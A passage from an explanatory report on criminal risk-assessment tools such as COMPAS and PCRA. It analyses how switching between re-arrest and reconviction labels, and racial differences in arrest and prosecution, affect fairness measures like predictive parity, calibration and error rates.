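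These results depend on which group has the higher conviction probability. If courts convicted 70% of re-arrested people in group A and 50% in group B, the predictive values would be 44.5% and 31.4%, and the tool would seem to overstate the risk of people in group B. The base rates would be 35% and 20%, further apart in relative terms than before. An auditor could not tell from a re-arrest audit which of these results to expect.

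### Which kinds of parity survive the change

If a tool has the same predictive value *v* in two groups under the re-arrest label, its predictive value in each group under the reconviction label is *v* times the probability that a re-arrested person in that group is convicted. Unless *v* is zero, exact predictive parity can therefore hold under both labels only if courts convict the same share of re-arrested people in each group.

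Unequal conviction probabilities can also create predictive parity where there was none. In ProPublica's counts, 63% of high-risk Black defendants and 59% of high-risk white defendants had a new arrest. Suppose, hypothetically, that courts had convicted 56% of the Black defendants and 60% of the white defendants among those re-arrested. Both predictive values under a reconviction label would then have been about 35%. If the conviction probabilities had been swapped, the gap would have grown from four points to almost five.

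Chouldechova found that COMPAS has approximate predictive parity at any high-risk cutoff of 4 or above. Since *c* multiplies the predictive value at every cutoff, a difference in *c* between groups would disrupt parity at all of them, and changing the cutoff would not restore it.

The same is true of calibration, because at each score the reconviction rate is *c* times the re-arrest rate. Suppose that in both groups, 70% of people with a score of 9 and 20% of people with a score of 2 are re-arrested. With the conviction probabilities from the example, the reconviction rates at a score of 9 are 35% in group A and 49% in group B, and at a score of 2 they are 10% and 14%. The ratio between the groups is the same at both scores, but the gap is 14 percentage points at a score of 9 and only 4 at a score of 2. The gap is therefore larger at the top of the scale, where people are most likely to lose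 their freedom because of their score.

Northpointe's defence of COMPAS also relied on a measure called the AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with a positive label has a higher score than a randomly chosen person with a negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Fogliato and colleagues put COMPAS's AUC for re-arrest at around 0.69 for both Black and white defendants. Their formula for the AUC under a narrower label, applied to reconviction, is:

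New AUC = (1 − *w*) × AUC + *w* / 2

Under the reconviction label, a share *w* of the people labelled negative were re-arrested but not reconvicted. Their scores have the same distribution as those of people who were reconvicted, so when one person from each group is compared, the reconvicted person has the higher score only half the time. In the worked example, *w* is one-third in group A and one-sixth in group B. A tool with an AUC of 0.69 in both groups would therefore have AUCs of about 0.63 in group A and 0.66 in group B under the reconviction label, and would look less accurate for group A than for group B.

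Changing the label upsets error rate balance more easily than predictive parity. Under the assumption made so far, equal false negative rates stay equal whatever the conviction probabilities. But equal false positive rates stay equal only if *w* is the same in both groups, and *w* depends on the re-arrest rate as well as on *c*. For example, suppose a tool has a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 40% in each of two groups, whose re-arrest rates are 50% and 40%. If courts convict 60% of re-arrested people in both groups, the false negative rates stay at 40%, but the false positive rates become 38.6% and 36.3%.

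### When the chance of conviction depends on the score

The probability of conviction may vary within the group, although assuming a single value is convenient. Risk tools generally give points for a criminal record, and a record may also affect what happens after the next arrest. For example, a prosecutor might offer diversion to someone with no record and insist on a guilty plea from someone with three convictions.

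Two other reasons come from how auditors build the label. The conviction probability is calculated per person rather than per arrest, so someone with three re-arrests gets a positive reconviction label if any of the three leads to a conviction. If each had an independent 40% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one conviction would be 78%. People with high scores probably have more re-arrests on average, and so more chances of being convicted. They may also have their first re-arrest sooner, which gives the courts more time to finish the case before the auditor stops collecting results.

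The relationship could also run in the opposite direction, with arrests of low-scoring people more likely to lead to conviction than arrests of high-scoring people. A middle-aged driver with no record may have a low score, but if police arrest them for drunk driving, a breath test makes conviction likely. A young man with a high score may live where police make many arrests on weak evidence and prosecutors later drop the cases.

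Let *c*H be the conviction probability among re-arrested people marked high risk, and *c*L the conviction probability among those marked low risk. The new false negative rate is then:

New FNR = (*c*L × FNR) / [*c*L × FNR + *c*H × (1 − FNR)]

The numerator counts convicted people with low-risk marks, and the denominator counts all convicted people, both as shares of everyone with a re-arrest. If *c*H equals *c*L, they cancel and the false negative rate doesn't change. If courts convict people marked high risk more often than those marked low risk, the rate falls, because the people who lose their positive labels are disproportionately those marked low risk. Switching from re-arrest to reconviction multiplies the odds of a low-risk mark among people with positive labels by *c*L / *c*H.

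The table applies this to group A. In every row, courts convict 250 of the group's 500 re-arrested people, so the base rate is 25%.

| Conviction probability in group A | False negative rate | Positive predictive value | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% at every score | 30.0% | 31.8% | 50.0% |
| 56% if marked high risk, 36% if marked low risk | 21.6% | 35.6% | 47.2% |
| 44% if marked high risk, 64% if marked low risk | 38.4% | 28.0% | 52.8% |

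In the middle row, every measure looks better than it would if the probability of conviction were constant, though the tool is no better at identifying who will be re-arrested. It is partly predicting how prosecutors and courts will treat the re-arrest. If this is because the tool gives points for past convictions and prosecutors pursue people with past convictions harder, then a person's criminal record affects the audit through both the score and the label.

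Changing the label can also change the gap between groups. If courts still convict 70% of re-arrested people in group B at every score, group B's false negative rate stays at 45%. Group A's falls to 21.6%, so the gap grows from 15 points to 23. An auditor who found equal false negative rates under the re-arrest label could find unequal ones under the reconviction label solely because a criminal record affected convictions more in one group than in the other.

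Equal overall conviction probabilities in the two groups are no longer enough for predictive parity. Predictive value depends only on people marked high risk, so the groups' *c*H values must match. Two groups with the figures in the first and middle rows would have identical re-arrest audits and identical overall conviction probabilities, but their predictive values under the reconviction label would differ by almost four points. An auditor who has both labels can check in a few minutes whether the simpler formulas apply by calculating the conviction probability separately for people marked high and low risk.

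The dropped cases could all come from one side of the cutoff, which would move the false negative rate much further. Fogliato and colleagues consider such extremes unlikely in the similar case of offenders whom police never catch. In their simulations, the chance of detection rose or fell smoothly with a person's risk, and the results suggested that undetected offenders would usually be spread across the score range.

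### Changing the label a tool learns from

An auditor who checks a finished tool against different records changes the audit label but not anyone's score. A developer can also change the training label, which is the outcome a statistical model learns to predict from past cases. That changes the scores and therefore who gets a high one.

A model trained on reconviction estimates the chance of re-arrest multiplied by the chance that the re-arrest leads to a conviction. If everyone has the same conviction probability, all the estimates shrink by the same factor and people stay in the same order, so an agency that marks the top fifth as high risk would mark the same people under either label. If conviction probabilities differ, the order can change. Someone with a 60% chance of re-arrest and a 50% chance of conviction if re-arrested has a 30% chance of reconviction, and ranks below someone with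 a 50% chance of re-arrest and a 70% chance of conviction, whose chance of reconviction is 35%.

Groups A and B show what this could mean for an agency with limited places. Suppose it can put 550 people under intensive supervision, and that all it knows about each person is their group and their original high or low mark. The chances of each outcome are:

| | Chance of re-arrest | Chance of reconviction |
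|---|---|---|
| Group A, marked high risk | 63.6% | 31.8% |
| Group B, marked high risk | 62.9% | 44.0% |
| Group A, marked low risk | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Group B, marked low risk | 27.7% | 19.4% |

A model trained on re-arrest ranks group A's high-risk people above group B's by less than a percentage point, so group A fills all 550 places. A model trained on reconviction selects group B's 350 high-risk people first, leaving 200 places for group A. If it fills those at random from group A's high-risk people, about 347 of the 550 people selected would be re-arrested, compared with 350 for the model trained on re-arrest. The two lists are almost equally good at identifying people who are re-arrested, but the first includes nobody from group B and the second is mostly group B. Their makeup differs this much only because the scores are so crude.

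Real tools seldom use race as an input. If the model here could not distinguish the groups, it could use only the original marks, and changing the training label would not change anyone's rank. Between these extremes, a model may learn part of the difference between groups from other inputs, such as where people live.

*Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) used health data to study this kind of selection under a fixed limit. Many models can usually predict a given outcome almost equally well but select somewhat different people. The paper found that changing the outcome could alter the selection considerably more than switching among such models for a single outcome. The data came from a well-known case in which a health system offered extra care to patients with high predicted costs. Black patients in the United States generally incur lower costs than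 white patients with the same needs, so the scores favoured healthier white patients. Predicting a more direct measure of health would have avoided much of the disparity.

The training label also affects which inputs are worth using. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, simulated people whose arrests depended on both their behaviour and how heavily police patrolled their neighbourhood. They fitted one model that used only past arrests and another that also used neighbourhood. The model that included neighbourhood always predicted future arrests better, but it predicted future offending worse when neighbourhood had little effect on behaviour.

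This happens because the same arrest record can reflect different amounts of offending in different places. Of two people with the same number of past arrests, the one in the more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there was more likely to lead to an arrest. That person is therefore less likely to offend again but may be more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests then raises their score when it should lower it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, in models where an input has a linear effect, leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome whenever its correlations with the true outcome and with the training label have opposite signs, given the other inputs.

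A similar problem could arise between re-arrest and reconviction. If police in one area make many arrests that prosecutors then drop, living there may raise a person's chance of re-arrest without raising their chance of reconviction. A developer can check for this directly because both outcomes are recorded. Comparing re-arrest with actual offending requires assumptions, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate offending even when they used real arrest data.

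When developers build a fairness requirement into training, it holds only for the training label. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give a small example with two groups, one with accurate labels and one in which a quarter of the labels are wrong. They train a classifier under the condition that it find the same share of positive cases in each group. It finds half of the positive cases in both groups according to the recorded labels, but half in the first group and two-thirds in the second according to the correct labels. An audit would need a label other than the training label to detect this difference.

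Changing the audit label can also change how much accuracy a fairness adjustment appears to lose. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a model, built on COMPAS data, that marks Black and other defendants high risk at similar rates. Measured against the outcome used in training, its accuracy for Black defendants was 31% lower than an unadjusted model's. The article then compares both models with records of who reoffended within two years. By this measure, the adjustment cut the number of Black defendants wrongly marked high risk from 63 to 2 and raised the number wrongly marked low risk from 107 to 250. Total errors rose, so the adjustment reduced accuracy by this measure too, but the added errors were of a kind that benefits defendants. The article argues that critics overstate such losses because arrest data are racially biased. Its follow-up records,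 which come from ProPublica, also count arrests, so they can't show how large the loss would be if measured by offences.

Pennsylvania changed the outcome label for its sentencing risk tool while still designing the tool. In April 2018, the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018) defined recidivism as a re-arrest within three years or a return to state prison for a technical violation. By that December, the definition required both an arrest and a conviction, according to WITF's *Algorithm to reform criminal sentencing in Pa. faces deluge of criticism* (2018). The Commission's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) kept the conviction requirement and excluded technical violations, and the Pennsylvania Code has the same definition. The tool took effect in July 2020, according to the Commission's *Risk Assessment* page. Between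 the two proposals, the Commission also replaced nine scales for general recidivism with one, so comparing the two versions would not isolate the effect of the label.

Much of the criticism at the 2018 hearings concerned predictive value. Only 52% of the people marked high risk were later re-arrested and convicted, and one opponent told WITF, "That's a coin flip." The Commission replied in its 2019 proposal with a table that divides 45,852 offenders into nearly equal low-risk and high-risk groups. It pointed out that the tool had marked 77% of the people who recidivated as high risk and 64% of those who did not as low risk, which means the false negative rate was 23% and the false positive rate was 36%.

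Neither side discussed how far these figures depended on the label. Some of the 10,967 false positives in the Commission's table may have been re-arrested but not convicted. If courts convicted three-quarters of re-arrested people at every score, applying the formulas above in reverse gives a predictive value of about 70% for re-arrest and a false positive rate of 28%, while the false negative rate stays at 23%. Three-quarters is an illustrative figure, and the true share may be higher because Pennsylvania counts acceptance into a diversion programme as a conviction. Among people marked high risk, the share cannot be lower than 52%, since that would imply more re-arrested people than there were people in the group.

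## How well do arrests track offending across racial groups?

An auditor switching from a re-arrest label to a reconviction label can calculate the conviction probability *c* from court records, but no record gives the arrest probability *a*, the share of a group's reoffenders whom police re-arrest. Researchers estimate *a* indirectly by comparing arrest records with what people admit to doing or with what victims describe. For violent crime, the two comparisons currently support opposite conclusions.

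### How arrest records misstate offending

Police make some arrests after a victim calls and others because an officer was already there. Research cited in the Urban Institute's *Racial and Ethnic Disparities throughout the Criminal Legal System* (2021) finds that police start more encounters in predominantly Black neighbourhoods, whatever the local crime rate. This disparity matters most for offences such as drug possession, which police find mainly by searching people. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences.

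An arrest for robbery or assault usually depends on a victim calling the police and witnesses agreeing to help. Where residents distrust the police or fear retaliation, fewer offences end in arrest. Heavy patrolling can cause some of that distrust, so the same neighbourhood may have too many drug arrests and too few robbery arrests relative to offending.

Probation and parole expose people to checks that others do not face, such as drug tests and home visits. The National Academies' *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023) describes growing evidence that many jurisdictions do little to help people under supervision find steady work and housing, but make great efforts to find technical reasons to lock them up again. An auditor can exclude technical violations, but an arrest for a gun that a parole officer finds during a home visit still counts as reoffending, although an unsupervised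 person with the same gun would probably not have been caught. A high risk score can also lead to closer supervision, which raises the chance of the outcome the tool predicts.

Police also arrest people who have done nothing. The earlier formula for the base rate, *r* × *a*, left these arrests out. If police arrest a share *f* of the people who don't reoffend, the base rate is:

*ra* + (1 − *r*)*f*

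Suppose that 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend and police catch 60% of those who do. If *f*, the share of non-reoffenders who are re-arrested, is 2% in one group and 8% in the other, the groups' re-arrest rates are 25.2% and 28.8%, a gap caused entirely by *f*. Researchers have not produced a good estimate of *f* by race from either self-reports or police records.

### Comparing arrests with what people admit

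*Racial Bias in Criminal Records* (Grunwald, 2024) compares young people's own reports of their crimes with their official arrest records. The data come from Pathways to Desistance, a study that followed 1,354 young people for seven years after courts found them guilty of serious offences. Interviewers repeatedly asked them which crimes they had committed. The arrest records cover Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona, from 2000 to 2010.

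Grunwald estimated that, for the same number of arrests, Black subjects had committed 53% fewer property offences, 30% fewer violent offences, 23% fewer drug offences and 56% fewer drink-driving offences than white subjects. The estimates for Hispanic subjects, again compared with white subjects, were 19% fewer drug offences and 46% fewer drink-driving offences.

Of drugs, violence, property crime and drink-driving, the Black-white gap is smallest for drugs and one of the largest for property crime, which victims normally report. Both findings contradict the usual expectation that the gap will be largest where police have the most discretion and smallest for violence. The gap for drink-driving does fit that expectation, since police mostly find drunk drivers by stopping cars.

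These estimates depend on how fully subjects reported their offences in interviews. If everyone admits half of their offences, the ratio between groups stays the same. But the comparison is biased if Black subjects admit a smaller share of their offences than white subjects do. For this to account for the whole gap in violent offences, the share that Black subjects admitted would have to be only 70% of the share that white subjects admitted. For property offences, it would have to be 47%.

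Grunwald developed a theory-based statistical test for differential reporting of this kind and found relatively little evidence of differences that would exaggerate the gaps, except possibly for drug trafficking. This makes it harder to attribute the results to differences in candour, though no test of the answers alone can show what people actually did. People who offend often may also struggle to remember whether they committed 30 thefts in a year or 60.

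The results are also hard to apply to outcome labels because Grunwald compares offending among people with the same number of arrests, while *a* is the chance of arrest among people who reoffend. The two measures can differ even if police treat everyone alike. Suppose police make an arrest for one offence in ten in both groups, and everyone commits either 2 offences or 10. Half of the first group and a fifth of the second commit 10. Among people with exactly one arrest, members of the first group have committed about 7.5 offences on average and members of the second about 4.8, or 36% fewer. One arrest is weak evidence of how much a person has offended, so the average still depends heavily on how much the group offends overall.

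Grunwald's figures therefore bear most directly on criminal history as an input. A tool that gives points for prior arrests treats three arrests as roughly the same past conduct whoever has them, but in this sample the conduct behind them differed by race. For the outcome label, the figures are suggestive. If *a* for white reoffenders were about three-quarters of *a* for Black reoffenders, that difference would account for the whole gap in base rates in Broward County. Even Grunwald's smallest gap, for drugs, would imply a ratio of 77% if it carried over to *a*.

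Most people scored by risk tools are older than the Pathways subjects, and many have shorter records. Fogliato and colleagues (2021) warn against extending self-report findings from such samples to older people or other places without careful thought.

### Comparing arrests with what victims describe

Victims of violent crime usually see the offender, so police can record the offender's apparent race even if they make no arrest. In the 2021 paper, Fogliato and colleagues used these records to calculate how often violent incidents end in arrest, by the offender's race. Their data came from the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), through which police agencies send the FBI details of each crime they know about. The sample contained about 3.5 million incidents from 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. More than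 three-quarters of the incidents were simple assaults.

NIBRS leaves out incidents that police never heard about. Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, tried to account for them in the same 16 states, using NIBRS data from 2006 to 2015. They used 11,145 incidents from the national victim survey to model how the chance that police find out depends on the type of offence, the injury, the weapon, the relationship between victim and offender, and other details. They then used these estimates to weight each police record, so that if police learn of half the incidents of a certain kind, each record of that kind counts as two offences.

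The table gives both papers' results. The adjusted odds compare white offenders with Black offenders in otherwise similar incidents, so a figure above 1 means an arrest is more likely if the offender is white.

| Offence | Arrests per 100 incidents known to police (2021 paper) | Adjusted odds (2021 paper) | Arrests per 100 incidents, including unreported ones (2023 paper) | Adjusted odds (2023 paper) |
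|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | Black 67, white 73 | 0.82, not significant | Not covered | Not covered |
| Rape (all sex offences in the 2023 paper) | Black 25, white 27 | 1.04, not significant | Black 5, white 5 | 1.00, not significant |
| Robbery | Black 19, white 36 | 1.27 | Black 9, white 17 | 1.23 |
| Aggravated assault | Black 44, white 62 | 1.03 | Black 25, white 34 | 1.03, not significant |
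| Simple assault | Black 43, white 57 | 1.04 | Black 18, white 22 | 1.01, not significant |

In the raw figures, incidents with white offenders led to arrest more often for every offence known to police, with large gaps for robbery and assault. Grunwald's figures for violence would suggest the reverse.

Counting unreported incidents lowers every arrest rate but changes the racial comparison much less. The 2023 paper estimates that police knew of 48% of violent offences by Black offenders and 44% of those by white offenders, a difference that could be due to chance. Arrests followed 17% of all violent offences by Black offenders and 21% of those by white offenders. The estimates for sex offences are too imprecise to compare, because their standard errors are almost as large as the reporting rates.

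Among known incidents, the adjustment accounts for most of the racial gap in arrest rates. Black robbery offenders have a 19% chance of arrest. The adjusted odds ratio of 1.27 implies a chance of about 23% for white offenders in similar incidents, compared with a raw figure of 36%. The adjusted differences for assault are so small that they are statistically significant only because the sample is huge. When Fogliato and colleagues allowed for similarities among incidents from the same police agency and year, the difference for aggravated assault was no longer significant.

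Geography accounts for much of the remaining racial gap in arrest rates. In Memphis, where 89% of simple assault offenders were Black, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, where 57% of the offenders were Black, 54% did. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so the statewide arrest rate was 20 percentage points higher for white offenders. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan, with an arrest rate of 20%, compared with 43% in the rest of the state.

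Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes against Black people, who are the victims of most violent crimes by Black offenders. Alternatively, residents may trust the police less and so help them less. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and differences in how agencies record crimes may also contribute.

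The adjusted figures help show whether police treat similar incidents alike, but an auditor needs the raw gap. A reoffender in Memphis who is not arrested is labeled a non-reoffender whether the cause is the officer, the witnesses or the city's clearance rate. The labels in an audit of all of Tennessee would therefore reflect a large racial difference in the probability of arrest for simple assault, while those in an audit of Memphis alone would reflect very little of it. Two auditors using these different datasets could reach different conclusions about label bias and both be right about their own data.

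The likelihood of arrest also varies with the victim's race. Among aggravated assaults known to police, 62% of those by white offenders on white victims led to arrest, compared with 43% of those by Black offenders on Black victims. The figure was 51% both for white offenders with Black victims and for Black offenders with white victims.

Both papers also tested whether a single adjusted estimate for race holds across different kinds of incident. They refitted their models on incidents with particular characteristics, such as only Black victims or only young offenders. If the model were right, the estimate for race would stay about the same, but it changed in size and sometimes in direction. For assaults, the 2021 paper found that being white was more strongly associated with arrest when the victim was white, whereas the 2023 paper found an association close to zero with white victims and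 strong with Black ones. The adjusted odds in the table are therefore best read as averages over quite different situations.

One study avoids some of these problems by comparing people who committed a crime together. Like others, Lantz and Wenger (2019), whose work Fogliato and colleagues describe, found that violent incidents were less likely to lead to arrest when the offender was Black. But when a Black person and a white person offended together, the Black offender was slightly more likely to be arrested. City, victim and type of crime can't explain that difference, because they are the same for both offenders. However, mixed-race groups of offenders are unusual, and the result may not hold for people who offend alone.

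The incident data also have gaps that no adjustment fills:

- They don't cover drug offences, drink-driving or most property crime, since nobody describes the offender.
- Police don't submit incidents that they decide are unfounded, and some of those may be real offences.
- Most Hispanic offenders appear as white, which blurs the comparison.
- Neither Florida, where ProPublica audited COMPAS, nor Pennsylvania is among the 16 states.

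These estimates are also arrest rates per offence, whereas *a* is a proportion of people. If each offence carried an independent chance of arrest, at the 2023 estimates of 17% for Black offenders and 21% for white offenders, Black reoffenders who commit one violent offence would be 81% as likely to be arrested as white reoffenders who commit one. Among people who commit five, 61% of Black reoffenders and 69% of white reoffenders would be arrested at least once, a ratio of 88%. Relative differences in arrest rates per offence therefore overstate relative differences in *a* for people who offend often. The chances are probably not independent or equal, since a small group of very active offenders run a low risk of arrest for each crime.

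### Is arrest for violence a nearly unbiased measure?

Many researchers who accept that drug arrests are a poor guide to drug offending think that arrests for violence are a much better guide to violent offending. If they are right, an auditor can avoid most label bias by counting only violent re-arrests. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) rely on this argument in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* and call violent arrest "the most unbiased criterion available".

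Some researchers argue that arrests for violent crime track offending reasonably well across racial groups, partly because police have less discretion over a robbery than over cannabis possession. They also cite victim surveys, in which people describe about 60% of robbers as Black, roughly in line with arrest records, and self-report studies that find similar racial differences in serious and violent offending. Others add that once police know about a violent crime, they are no more likely to arrest a Black offender than a white one, which the NIBRS figures support.

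Homicide counts provide a further check because they do not depend on whether anyone is arrested. According to the National Academies, the homicide victimisation rate in 2015 was 35.4 per 100,000 for Black men and 3.6 for white men. Most violence is between people of the same race, so biased arrests are very unlikely to explain the whole racial difference in lethal violence when the gap in deaths is this large. The National Academies attribute a substantial part of Black-white differences in victimisation and offending to neighbourhood conditions, poverty and exposure to high-risk peers. The gap in serious nonlethal violence is much smaller, at 8.9 victimisations per 1,000 for Black people and 6.8 for white people. These figures do not measure whether police catch the same share of offenders in each group.

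Skeem and Lowenkamp tested the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people and how to help them. The abstract lists 34,794 offenders, but the analysis covers 33,074, half of them Black and half white. Each Black offender was matched with a white offender of the same age and sex who had committed the same type of offence. The follow-up lasted at least a year and averaged nearly three.

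The table gives the percentage of people with a new arrest in each risk category.

| PCRA category | Any arrest, Black | Any arrest, white | Violent arrest, Black | Violent arrest, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Low/moderate | 30% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| Moderate | 49% | 48% | 16% | 14% |
| High | 62% | 66% | 23% | 19% |

By this standard the PCRA is close to calibrated. The chance of arrest rose with the score at a similar rate in both groups. For arrests of any kind, race did not significantly improve prediction beyond the score. For violent arrests, the criterion Skeem and Lowenkamp trust most, white offenders had slightly lower odds of arrest than Black offenders with the same score, which they interpret as a modest overestimate of white offenders' risk.

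In the matched sample, Black offenders scored 7.4 on average and white offenders 6.2, on an 18-point scale. The two distributions overlap by about 86%. Without matching, the averages are 7.7 and 5.8, because Black offenders in the federal system are younger and more often male. Criminal history accounts for two-thirds of the gap in the matched sample, and the number of prior arrests contributes more than any other item. Skeem and Lowenkamp stress that a difference in average scores isn't by itself evidence of bias, since it may reflect a real difference in risk, but they accept that some uses of the scores could add to racial disparities in imprisonment.

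They also address the objection that biased records of past arrests may only predict biased future arrests. They reject it for three reasons: criminal history predicts violent arrest about equally well for both groups, the PCRA's other items improve the prediction, and tools like it also predict self-reported offending. The first two reasons don't answer the objection, because arrest is still the outcome. If police catch one group more often, its members collect more prior arrests and more new ones. Their scores and labels rise together, so much of the difference in arrest rates disappears when an auditor compares people with the same score. Self-reported offending is a better test, but that evidence comes from other studies, mostly of other tools, and would need to hold within each racial group.

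Fogliato and colleagues replied in 2021 that if the racial mix of people arrested for violence roughly matches the mix described in victim surveys, police catch roughly equal shares of offenders from each group on average, but two individual offenders may still face different chances of arrest. That chance depends on the city, the type of offence and the victim. A tool trained on re-arrests in Memphis and Nashville would understate the risk of the kinds of people who are more common in Memphis. It would also understate the risk of people who commit rape, since a reported rape leads to arrest less than half as often as a reported aggravated assault.

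A group's share of arrests can be close to its share of offences even when its chance of arrest differs considerably from that of other groups. In the 2023 estimates, white people commit 61% of the violent offences. With arrest rates of 21% for white offenders and 17% for other offenders, white people would account for 66% of the arrests. The two shares are only five points apart, but white offenders are almost a quarter more likely to be arrested.

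This reply undermines the claim that violent arrests are unbiased, but it does not support the more common worry that they exaggerate Black offending. In the raw NIBRS figures, violent arrests understate Black offending relative to white offending. If the same is true for people under federal supervision, the PCRA underestimates Black offenders' risk of violence by more than the table suggests. If Grunwald's 30% gap applied to them instead, the small differences in violent arrest within each category would reverse, and the PCRA would overestimate Black offenders' risk.

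Much of this conflict may come from differences in the people and places studied. Grunwald's subjects were serious young offenders in two counties, while NIBRS covers anyone whom a victim or witness described to police in 16 states. Self-reports also include fights that nobody would have mentioned to the police or to a survey interviewer. Results also depend on the method used, even within the Pathways data. Fogliato and colleagues (2023) note that two earlier analyses of those data found no racial disparities in arrests. The findings may still be consistent, since two groups can have similar numbers of arrests while one of them has committed fewer offences. They also cite a 1970s survey of jail inmates that found no racial difference in the chance of arrest per violent crime.

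No single correction for race fits all this evidence. For drugs and drink-driving, Grunwald's estimates and the research on patrols both suggest that arrests overstate Black offending relative to white offending. Self-reports suggest the same for property crime, but there are no comparable data from victims to check them against. For robbery and assault, the larger and more geographically varied data suggest that arrests understate Black offending relative to white offending, mainly because arrest rates are low in some cities with many Black residents. The direction of bias in a label that counts any arrest therefore depends on its mix of offences. Restricting the label to violence removes the drug arrests, but in the PCRA data it also cuts the base rate from 27% to 7%, which leaves far fewer positive labels for estimating error rates.

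Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, reviewed the extensive research on race and arrest. They found that most tests of risk tools still in effect treat arrests as an unbiased measure of crime, and that few researchers had tried to measure how much bias this passes on to the tools. However, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) had estimated it by filling in the unobserved offences of different demographic groups.

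The main studies here use arrest data from 2016 or earlier. Arrest rates in the United States fell sharply in 2020 and were still below 2019 levels in 2024, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* (2025). If arrests fall more than crime does, *a* falls, and unless it falls by the same proportion for every group, the older estimates of the racial gap no longer apply.

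## Do convictions correct the bias in arrests or add to it?

A conviction starts with an arrest or a charge, so a reconviction label can't recover offences that police missed. Prosecutors and courts can only shorten the list of arrested people. Dropping the case of someone who did nothing makes the label more accurate, but dropping the case of someone who did commit the offence adds to the reoffenders it misses.

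How far convictions correct the bias in arrests depends on which cases courts drop. In the earlier example of false arrests, the two groups reoffend at the same rate, but their re-arrest rates are 25.2% and 28.8% because police arrest more non-reoffenders in the second group. If courts convict 60% of the arrested reoffenders and 10% of the arrested non-reoffenders, the reconviction rates are 14.5% and 14.9%, and the spurious gap nearly disappears. If courts instead convict 60% of both, the rates are 15.1% and 17.3%, and the second group's rate is still 14% higher than the first's.

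When courts filter out mistaken arrests, the conviction probability *c* is 58% in the first group and 52% in the second. But an auditor who finds a lower *c* in the second group can't tell from that alone whether courts corrected bad arrests or prosecutors dropped more of that group's sound cases.

### How each step could change *c*

| Step after arrest | Could raise a group's *c* | Could lower a group's *c* |
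|---|---|---|
| Screening | Prosecutors take police reports at face value and accept weak cases | Prosecutors reject cases with a doubtful search or a reluctant witness |
| Charging | More charges give more chances of a conviction, and more to bargain with | Prosecutors leave out charges they can't prove |
| Diversion | Rules shut out people with a criminal record, who go to court instead | More of the group enters programmes that end in dismissal |
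| Detention | People in jail plead guilty to get home sooner | Judges release more of the group before trial |
| Plea | People with a defence accept a light sentence rather than risk a trial | Prosecutors drop one case in return for a plea in another |
| Trial | Jurors are readier to believe accusations against the group | Judges or jurors acquit because the evidence is thin |

Prosecutors, not judges, make most decisions to dismiss cases, according to the Safety and Justice Challenge, a US programme to reduce the use of jails. It says the reasons include problems with evidence, uncooperative victims or witnesses, and plea deals in other cases. None of these reasons shows that the person is innocent. Even a well-supported arrest can get a negative label if the person pleads guilty to an older offence and the prosecutor drops the new one as part of the deal.

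Diversion is the hardest step to study. The National Academies point out that agencies don't routinely report data on diversion and informal handling of cases, so nobody has a complete picture of where racial disparities arise.

### Whose cases do prosecutors drop?

In California's records, *c* differs by race, but not in the same direction for every minority group. *Racial Disparities in California Criminal History Data* (Light and Kim, 2024) uses the state's records of all 19.1 million felony and misdemeanour arrests from 2006 to 2018. Black people accounted for 17.9% of arrests, 16.7% of the cases that prosecutors accepted and 16.4% of convictions. White people accounted for 36.3% of arrests and 36.6% of convictions, and Hispanic people for 40.5% of arrests and 42.4% of convictions. These shares imply that an arrest of a Black person was about 9% less likely than an arrest of a white person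 to end in conviction, and an arrest of a Hispanic person about 4% more likely.

Light and Kim mainly study resisting arrest, a charge for which the arresting officer is usually the chief witness. For every 100 arrests of white people there were 32 convictions, compared with 27 for Black people and 36 for Hispanic people. In a companion fact sheet on illegal gun possession from the University of Wisconsin-Madison (2024), the Black arrest rate was 12.3 times the white rate, and the Black prosecution and conviction rates were both 11.0 times the white rates. The gap narrowed only when prosecutors decided which cases to take.

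*Arrested but Not Prosecuted*, an article on California's Racial Justice Act, finds that in virtually every county a smaller share of Black and Hispanic arrests than of white arrests reaches court. (Light and Kim's statewide figures for Hispanic people could still be right if Hispanic people are concentrated in counties that prosecute most arrests.) The article favors the explanation that police arrest Black and Hispanic people on weaker evidence, which would make the lower prosecution rate a symptom of over-policing rather than leniency. If that is correct, the arrests that drop out are disproportionately those made on weak evidence, and a reconviction label is better than a re-arrest label for the reason its supporters give.

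But prosecutors may drop a case for weak evidence even when police arrested the right person. In firearm cases in St. Louis between 2015 and 2018, prosecutors were more likely to dismiss a case at screening if the victim was Black. Because most violence is between people of the same race, the defendants in those dismissed cases are mostly Black, and many of them may well have fired the gun. Low arrest rates for violence already leave many offenses out of the data, and dismissing these cases would leave out more.

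Dismissals can also come after screening. In Manhattan, the district attorney's office prosecuted nearly every case that police brought, with no marked racial difference at screening. But Black and Latino defendants were more likely than similar white defendants to have their cases dismissed later, especially for misdemeanour drug offences. An auditor who looked only at screening would have concluded that *c* was about the same across racial groups.

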